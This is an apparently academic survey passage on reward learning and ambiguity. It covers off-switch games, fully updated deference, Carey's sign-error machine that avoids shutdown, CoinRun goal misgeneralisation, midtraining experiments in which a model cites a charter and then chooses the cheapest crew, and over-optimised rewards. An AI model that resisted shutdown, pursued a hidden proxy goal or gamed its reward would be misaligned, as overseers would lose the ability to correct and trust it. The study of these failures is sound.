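Odds that stay at 9 to 1 do no harm if the same action is best under both rewards. In the drinks example, suppose the learner assigns probability 0.9 to the rewards (3, 2, 1) for coffee, tea and juice, and 0.1 to (3, 1, 2). When the coffee runs out, tea has an average reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 and juice has 1.1, so the learner brings tea. A second learner with the same data and the opposite prior brings juice. Enough evidence normally makes two Bayesian learners agree, provided neither rules out the truth at the start, but more mornings with coffee will never make these two agree about tea.

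Rohin Shah argued for ignoring such ambiguity in a discussion under Michael Cohen's *IRL in General Environments*, a proposal for extending IRL beyond simple simulated worlds. Another commenter suspected that Russell's plan amounted to running IRL to find the one true utility function. Shah disagreed, saying that uncertainty about preferences was key to Russell's account. A commenter then pointed out that when a utility function is unidentifiable, a Bayesian agent never becomes certain of it, even in the limit. Shah agreed, but asked why the agent would need to be certain of it "if you have certainty about the policy". The commenter replied that they had been making a different, tangential point.

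Shah's question has a good answer only where the remaining rewards favor different actions. A machine that is unsure only about potential shaping is still sure which policy to follow, but in the kitchen without coffee it is unsure of both the reward and the policy.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Another objection to Russell's proposal, known as the problem of fully updated deference, applies even when the data can fully identify the reward. A machine that defers to people because they know something it doesn't can learn it by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. It may also foresee this and avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act on its own.

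In the holiday example, suppose the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Waiting for her permission is then worth 9 − 1.2 = 7.8. If the machine could disable the switch, study her until it knew U and then decide, it would get 9. It would disable the switch even if studying her reduced that payoff by 1. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the reward, but they acknowledge that other sources could give the robot an incentive to disable the switch, learn and then choose.

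This machine does no harm if its final beliefs are correct, but people want an off switch mainly in case they aren't. If its study really reveals U, the user ends up with 9 instead of 7.8, or 8 after subtracting 1 for the study, and she has lost only a veto that she sometimes used badly.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as MIRI's response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI whose makers believe it is optimising their preferences. The AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It might listen to what people said about colour, but if every reward it considers possible involves paperclips, no protest can persuade it to make something else.

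These arguments concern an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In the discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, Shah said that the AI systems people build will look nothing like one. A commenter replied that any competent agent needs a fairly accurate model of the world, so it will roughly approximate the ideal and should be expected to share its failures. Shah answered that dividing an agent into goals, a world model and planning was the wrong way to think about it. The arguments are therefore more worrying for a system designed to maintain explicit beliefs about rewards than for one that doesn't have them.

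### Whether lasting ambiguity preserves deference

If a machine stops deferring once it has finished learning, ambiguity about the reward might help, because a machine that can never finish learning would never stop deferring. The formula for the gain from waiting shows when this works.

In the kitchen without coffee, the machine can bring tea for an average reward of 1.9, or ask first and get 2 whichever reward is true. Asking is therefore worth 0.1, and watching the person for a thousand more mornings with coffee would not change that, though it might have resolved ordinary uncertainty. Here the ambiguity does strengthen deference, because she can tell the machine something it cannot learn by watching her. The effect ends once she answers, although other unfamiliar choices may give the machine new reasons to ask.

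The smoker in Christiano's problem is different. Smoking may be 2.2 units better for him than abstaining, or 1.8 units worse if a craving drives him to smoke. When an assistant offers to fetch his cigarettes, he says yes nine times in ten whichever is true, because a craving would affect his answer as well as his smoking. The covariance between his permission and the true value of smoking is therefore zero.

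If the assistant considers the two accounts equally likely, the average value of fetching the cigarettes is 0.2. Asking first is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it fetches them without asking. If it gives the first account a probability of 40 per cent, the average is 0.4 × 2.2 − 0.6 × 1.8 = −0.2, and it refuses whatever he says. Under a worst-case rule, it would fetch them whatever he says, because the largest possible regret is 1.8 for fetching and 2.2 for refusing. In all these cases the assistant is highly uncertain about what is good for him but has no reason to listen to him.

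| Why two rewards fit the data | Does the best action differ? | Does the person's answer differ? | Effect on deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | No | No | None, and none is needed |
| Tea and juice are in an unknown order | Yes | Yes | The machine has a lasting reason to ask, until she answers |
| A wish to smoke or a craving | Yes | No | Asking is useless, and the prior decides |

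Lasting ambiguity about the reward gives an AI more reason to defer to a person only if the person's intervention would help it distinguish between the remaining rewards. The intervention can't help if everything the person might do is ambiguous, as it is when the AI allows any planner, meaning any way of turning a reward into behaviour. Pressing the off switch is also behaviour, so someone who presses it may want the machine to stop or may be choosing the opposite of what they want.

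The smoker's assistant could instead ask him in the morning, when he has no craving, but it would have to assume that he judges better then.

### When a false model disables the switch

A machine can also be confident in the wrong reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied games in which the machine's program has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. A machine with the error calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, it values that action at 54, but the action is worth −50.

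This combination occurs 5 per cent of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average result. No other outcome gives more than 2, so the person expects a loss whatever she recommends. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. Shutdown gives 0, while the faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing, whatever the value of θ, so it treats the instruction as one of the person's occasional mistakes. Under the off-switch theorem, it has no reason to wait, because it assigns zero probability to continuing being bad.

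Carey compares this with a machine that must shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and then, if the machine takes the risky path anyway, order it to stop. The payoff is 1 when the machine's program is correct and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the shutdown button, it does so and the expected loss returns.

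Compensating the machine for shutting down isn't reliable either. If the compensation is large, even a machine with a correct program shuts down and produces nothing. If it exactly matches what the machine expects to gain from continuing, the machine lets itself be shut down when avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button when that would leave it slightly better off.

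A wrong prior can cause the same failure as a sign error. Carey therefore calls the off-switch theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless the designers get the prior and the reward model exactly right. That standard is stricter than the examples require. The theorem requires the machine to assign some probability to the action being bad, and a machine with many small errors in its prior could still do that. But designers can't easily tell whether the prior allows for the mistake that will matter.

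An AI that starts with a good prior might not keep it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a system that modifies itself to do better on a narrow measure and discards distinctions that seem irrelevant to its reward. If it can no longer represent consent, for example, it treats people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper includes this in a classification of possible failures and doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

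Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues (2017) in which a machine tests its model of a person before relying on it. The machine follows the person's instructions for a fixed number of steps, then checks how accurately the model predicts them. With enough instructions, this could expose a model that predicts badly. The smoker's assistant couldn't detect a wrong model this way, because both accounts of his smoking predict his instructions equally well.

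## Whether the dispute carries over to language models

The arguments so far mostly concern a machine that infers a reward function from what people do and then maximises it. A language model instead first learns to predict a huge amount of text, then trains on example answers and usually on judgements of its own answers. The theorems about inferring rewards from behaviour may therefore matter less for language models, or apply to a different part of the training process.

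### The case that language models escape the problem

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse reports that people sometimes respond to this kind of research by asking "Isn't that outdated, compared to LLMs?" Skalse partly agrees. Developers train large language models mainly on examples and optimise a reward only afterwards, and Skalse accepts that "the reward optimisation step is not essential", because examples or prompts alone can produce similar results. Shah made the related claim that the AI systems people build will look nothing like an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

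Language can convey preferences that behaviour leaves ambiguous. Suppose a woman never picks the dishes with nuts at her canteen. An assistant with only a record of her meals can't tell whether she dislikes nuts or is allergic to them, and the difference matters when the kitchen staff aren't sure whether a sauce contains nuts. She can tell the assistant which it is in one sentence. If the assistant is a language model trained on text about allergies, she also doesn't have to explain how bad a reaction could be.

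Developers can use language in the same way. They can write down that an assistant should ask before it spends a user's money, instead of hoping it will infer this from thousands of purchases. If the assistant gets a case wrong, they can add examples of the right answer and train it again. Armstrong's optimistic scenario relied on much the same resources, namely a few labels and a large library of human writing about human motives.

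This is a good reply to the worry that a machine can't find out what people want. Soares's machine built smiling dolls because its data didn't show that minds matter, but a current language model can easily explain why a smiling doll isn't a happy person. The reply is weaker as an argument about what the system will do, because a system that can describe what people want may still have learned to pursue something else.

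### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the far right, so heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward on every level.

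The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its success rate alone could have hidden this, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

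"Move right" fits the agent's behaviour even better than "reach the end of the level". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall.

The biases of the training method help to determine which goal an agent learns. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although its training gave it no reason to favour colour over shape. Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require strict ambiguity, since agents sometimes kept a false goal even when the training data contradicted it. They still relied partly on location when the target in training could be anywhere within a small region in the top right of the maze,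 instead of always in the corner.

More varied training made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level.

If the separating levels are rarer, ordinary training may give them too little weight. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level in 10,000. An agent that always runs right loses 10 on that level, but only 0.001 per level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training against an adversary that searches for the levels where the agent loses most. In this example, the adversary would keep choosing the rare level. The study finds that this training reduces goal misgeneralisation.

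*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a general version of the problem and proves that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation. Like the theorem about changed dynamics, this result shows what can happen but not how often.

### What the system has learned to pursue

Langosco and colleagues compare their result with what Amin and Singh called experimental ambiguity, where two rewards agree in the situations observed but differ elsewhere. The comparison is only partly right, because the uncertainty in the CoinRun experiment was about the goal the agent had learned. The designers' goal was known, since they wrote the reward themselves and it was correct.

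Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. Even if a learner recovered a person's reward exactly, a system trained on that reward could learn a proxy for it. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem. Skalse acknowledges that the theory of reward learning doesn't help with it and that it may be the bigger problem. Conversely, a system that faithfully pursued its training reward would do harm if that reward were wrong.

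Researchers also have better tools for studying AI systems than for studying people. They can run a system through a million artificial situations. They usually know which goal they intended, so they can design situations that separate it from any rival goal they think of. But they may fail to think of a rival, as the designers of the tank classifier did when they overlooked the weather.

### Two motives that fit the same examples

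In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models. Midtraining is a stage in which a model reads documents about how it should behave. It comes after the model has learned to predict text in general and before it trains on example answers. Developers hope the documents will settle questions that the examples leave open.

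The researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One way to do this is to follow a charter, which assigns the work to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year and does not mention cost. The other is to hire the cheapest crew. One copy had already been trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other on as much text about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained both copies on 8,192 example answers they had written, in which both rules pick the same crew. They repeated this training with 2 per cent of the examples replaced, and tested every model on cases where the two rules pick different crews.

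| Documents the model had read | Example answers | Choices that agreed with the documents |
|---|---|---|
| About the charter | All fit both rules | 90% |
| About the charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| About profit | All fit both rules | 92% |
| About profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the examples fitted both rules, the documents determined which one the model followed. This supports the case for language models, because written material resolved an ambiguity that the examples left open. But 164 examples favouring the other rule undid most of the effect. Changing 2 per cent of the training levels in CoinRun also had a large effect. Nearly all the data in both experiments gave no information about which goal was right, so the few examples that did had great influence. Developers can therefore correct a learned goal with a few examples, but they can also spoil it by accidentally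 including a few bad ones.

The mixed training seems to have produced a compromise more than a clean change of goal. After this training, the model that had read about the charter followed it less often as the charter's crew became more expensive, while the model trained only on ambiguous examples followed it at about the same rate whatever the price.

Asking the models about their motives didn't reveal the difference. Both had learned the charter equally well and were about equally likely to answer that they put rules before profit. In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different model that wrote out its reasoning. It often discussed the charter's rules in that reasoning, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

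Written rules also had a limited effect when no example answer showed how to apply them. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the examples. The documents raised the rate of compliance with these two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

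Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, and they expect that leading companies have better methods than the public ones they used. Other evidence is mixed. They cite Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found, in a post on Anthropic's research blog, that training on documents about a written constitution improved a model's behaviour in unfamiliar agent tasks, and that the benefit could survive later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports that the effects tended to disappear once a model had been trained to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

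### Inferring a model's objective from its outputs

Inferring what an AI system has learned to pursue is also an IRL problem, with the system as the demonstrator. Several rewards may again fit everything it does, and the planner theorem applies to machines as well as people. Two studies from 2025 attempted this inference with language models whose training reward was already known.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained models with at most 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model family, they then collected 20,000 pairs of completions, each with one from before this training and one from after. The learner had to find a reward that scores the later completion higher. Their method, failure-aware IRL, puts extra weight on pairs that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and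 requires a wider margin between the two scores in those pairs.

The researchers prove that the wider margin shrinks the feasible set. This result is weaker than it sounds, because adding a constraint can never enlarge a set. They chose the margin rather than deriving it from new data, and the smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward.

The results for Pythia-410M, reported as an AUC and a distance, show why this matters. The AUC is the chance that the learned reward scores a random completion from the detoxified model above a random one from the original model. The distance compares the learned and true rewards after removing differences in scale and any constant offset. It ranges from 0 if the rewards then match to 2 if they are opposite.

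| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-margin IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, true labels identify failures | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, true labels identify failures | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, no labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, no labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

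The reward that predicted best was further from the true reward than the reward from either standard method, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. The paper's method brought the reward closer when it used the true labels to identify failures, but an auditor who had those labels would already know much of what the audit is meant to find.

A reward can rank every output correctly and still be this far off. Suppose three completions have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and learned rewards of 0, 9 and 10. The ranking is perfect, but the distance is about 0.84. As in the earlier gambles, getting the sizes wrong can lead to the wrong choice. The learned reward gives a higher value to the middle completion than to an even chance of the best or the worst, although the gamble has the higher expected true reward.

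An inaccurate reward may still be good enough for retraining. When Patel and colleagues trained a new model on a failure-aware reward, about 6 per cent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9 per cent for a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent for the true reward.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, mainly on the same detoxification task. Their method splits the pairs of completions into five batches and updates the distribution after each. On Llama-3.2-1B, this gave about the same accuracy as a single update, but the distribution became much narrower, with the logarithm of its squared volume (the log-determinant of the covariance) falling from −196 to −897.

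The reduction is large in total, but it is spread over many dimensions. If the reward has 2,048 weights, one for each number in the model's internal representation of a text, the uncertainty about a typical weight fell by only about 16 per cent. A narrow distribution can also be wrong. The learner that assumed a false discount factor was almost certain of an incorrect value for the meal.

Training a language model on the reward inferred from the first batch produced broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words. Training on rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent. A reward that is still poorly determined can therefore seriously degrade a language model's output. However, the first batch contained only a fifth of the data, so scarce data may explain the failure better than ambiguity that would remain with unlimited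 data.

Both studies judge an inferred reward by comparing it with the reward used in training, which cannot reveal goal misgeneralisation. An auditor who watched the CoinRun agent only on its training levels might conclude that it wanted the coin. That conclusion would match the training reward exactly and predict the agent's moves on those levels, but it would be wrong about the agent's goal. Accurate predictions are evidence for an inferred reward only if they cover situations where other candidate rewards imply different behaviour.

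### A reward that only has to be useful

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) address an easier problem in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their method, PARED, learns a reward from demonstrations, and the reward only has to improve a model's answers. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations in the main experiment, half for adults and half for children. PARED describes each answer by eight features: its length, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, and its shares of five topics. A simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration.

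The classifier did this well, with an AUC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. But when the researchers used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers from one model, the chosen answer beat a random alternative in only 58.2 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much. Ranking answers from one writer is also a different task from telling two writers apart.

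PARED did better as a training signal. Training Qwen2.5-3B directly on the demonstrations produced answers that beat the original model's 79 per cent of the time, as judged by another language model. The researchers then trained the resulting model further on PARED's reward, either keeping the classifier fixed or updating it to separate the demonstrations from the model's latest answers. The table shows the results.

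| Features | Win rate with a fixed classifier | Win rate with an updated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With all eight features and a fixed classifier, the model learned to write longer answers because the reward rose with length. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more typical of the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. This is another case of an over-optimised reward, and removing one feature prevented most of the damage. The demonstrations had not ruled out this bad reward, but the developers did so by choosing which features to use.

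PARED doesn't always beat simpler methods. On Gemma 3-4B, training on PARED's reward after the demonstrations gave a win rate of 61.8 per cent, while training on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave 75.9 per cent.

PARED supports the view that a system can behave well without anyone identifying the right reward, but it is not a way to find out what the demonstrator valued. If training succeeded completely, the classifier could no longer distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations, so every answer would get the same reward. That reward would be as uninformative as the all-zero reward, even though the model behaved as its developers wanted.

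### When there is nothing to copy

Skalse's reply to those who consider reward learning outdated rests on the earlier point that imitation can't take chess programs far beyond the players they copy. Reward optimisation, by contrast, is "not inherently limited by what we already know how to do". Skalse wrote in 2025 that people mainly used language models to automate familiar work, and expected rewards to become important again once people wanted more than that. A system would then need a reward function, or something close to one, to optimise in a large and open-ended domain.

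The argument doesn't depend on a particular training algorithm. If a language model writes a hundred plans and a program keeps the one with the highest score, it still matters where the score came from.

Developers also don't always have to infer a reward from human behaviour. A program can often check whether code works or a proof is valid, and developers can use the result as a reward. A system could outperform every programmer this way without anyone working out what programmers value. Where no automatic check exists, people can often judge work they couldn't have produced.

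Neither alternative works well for a task such as planning a country's hospitals for the next thirty years. No program can check the plan, its results come too late to train on, and experts may not be able to tell an excellent plan from one that only looks excellent. A reward for this task would have to generalise from judgements of simpler plans, and many rewards would fit those judgements. Developers would then face both the original ambiguity about what people want and the risk that the system learns to pursue something else.

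### Tests on current models

Baines and colleagues used an invented world to limit interference from the models' existing knowledge. This made the experiment cleaner, but the case for language models depends on that knowledge. A more direct test would use two goals that are discussed widely in the model's pretraining data. For example, a customer-service assistant could be trained only on cases where solving the customer's problem also earns the highest satisfaction rating.

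Researchers would train many copies of a model with different random seeds, putting each through the complete training of a released model and giving written principles to half of them. They would then test the copies on cases where an honest solution lowers the rating. General knowledge would have resolved the ambiguity if nearly all the copies chose the honest solution without any example showing which goal mattered more, but not if copies with the same training data split between the two goals. Researchers could measure how much the written principles added by comparing the two halves.

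*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the scale such a study could aim for. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and treats the problem as predicting the agents' behaviour from how they trained. If researchers could make such predictions for language models, they would know before release which ambiguities in the training data were dangerous.

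Audits need a harder test too. One team could train models that pursue goals different from their training reward, and confirm this in situations it keeps secret. A second team would infer each model's goal from other outputs and predict its choices in the secret situations. The second team should also be allowed to answer that the outputs fit several goals, since a confident wrong answer is worse than admitting ambiguity.

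The same experiments could test the claim that developers can correct a language model. Researchers could correct the customer-service assistant with a few examples about refunds and then test it on delivery complaints, where the same two goals conflict. The test should measure what the assistant does for customers, because the models that had read the charter kept endorsing it after they stopped following it.
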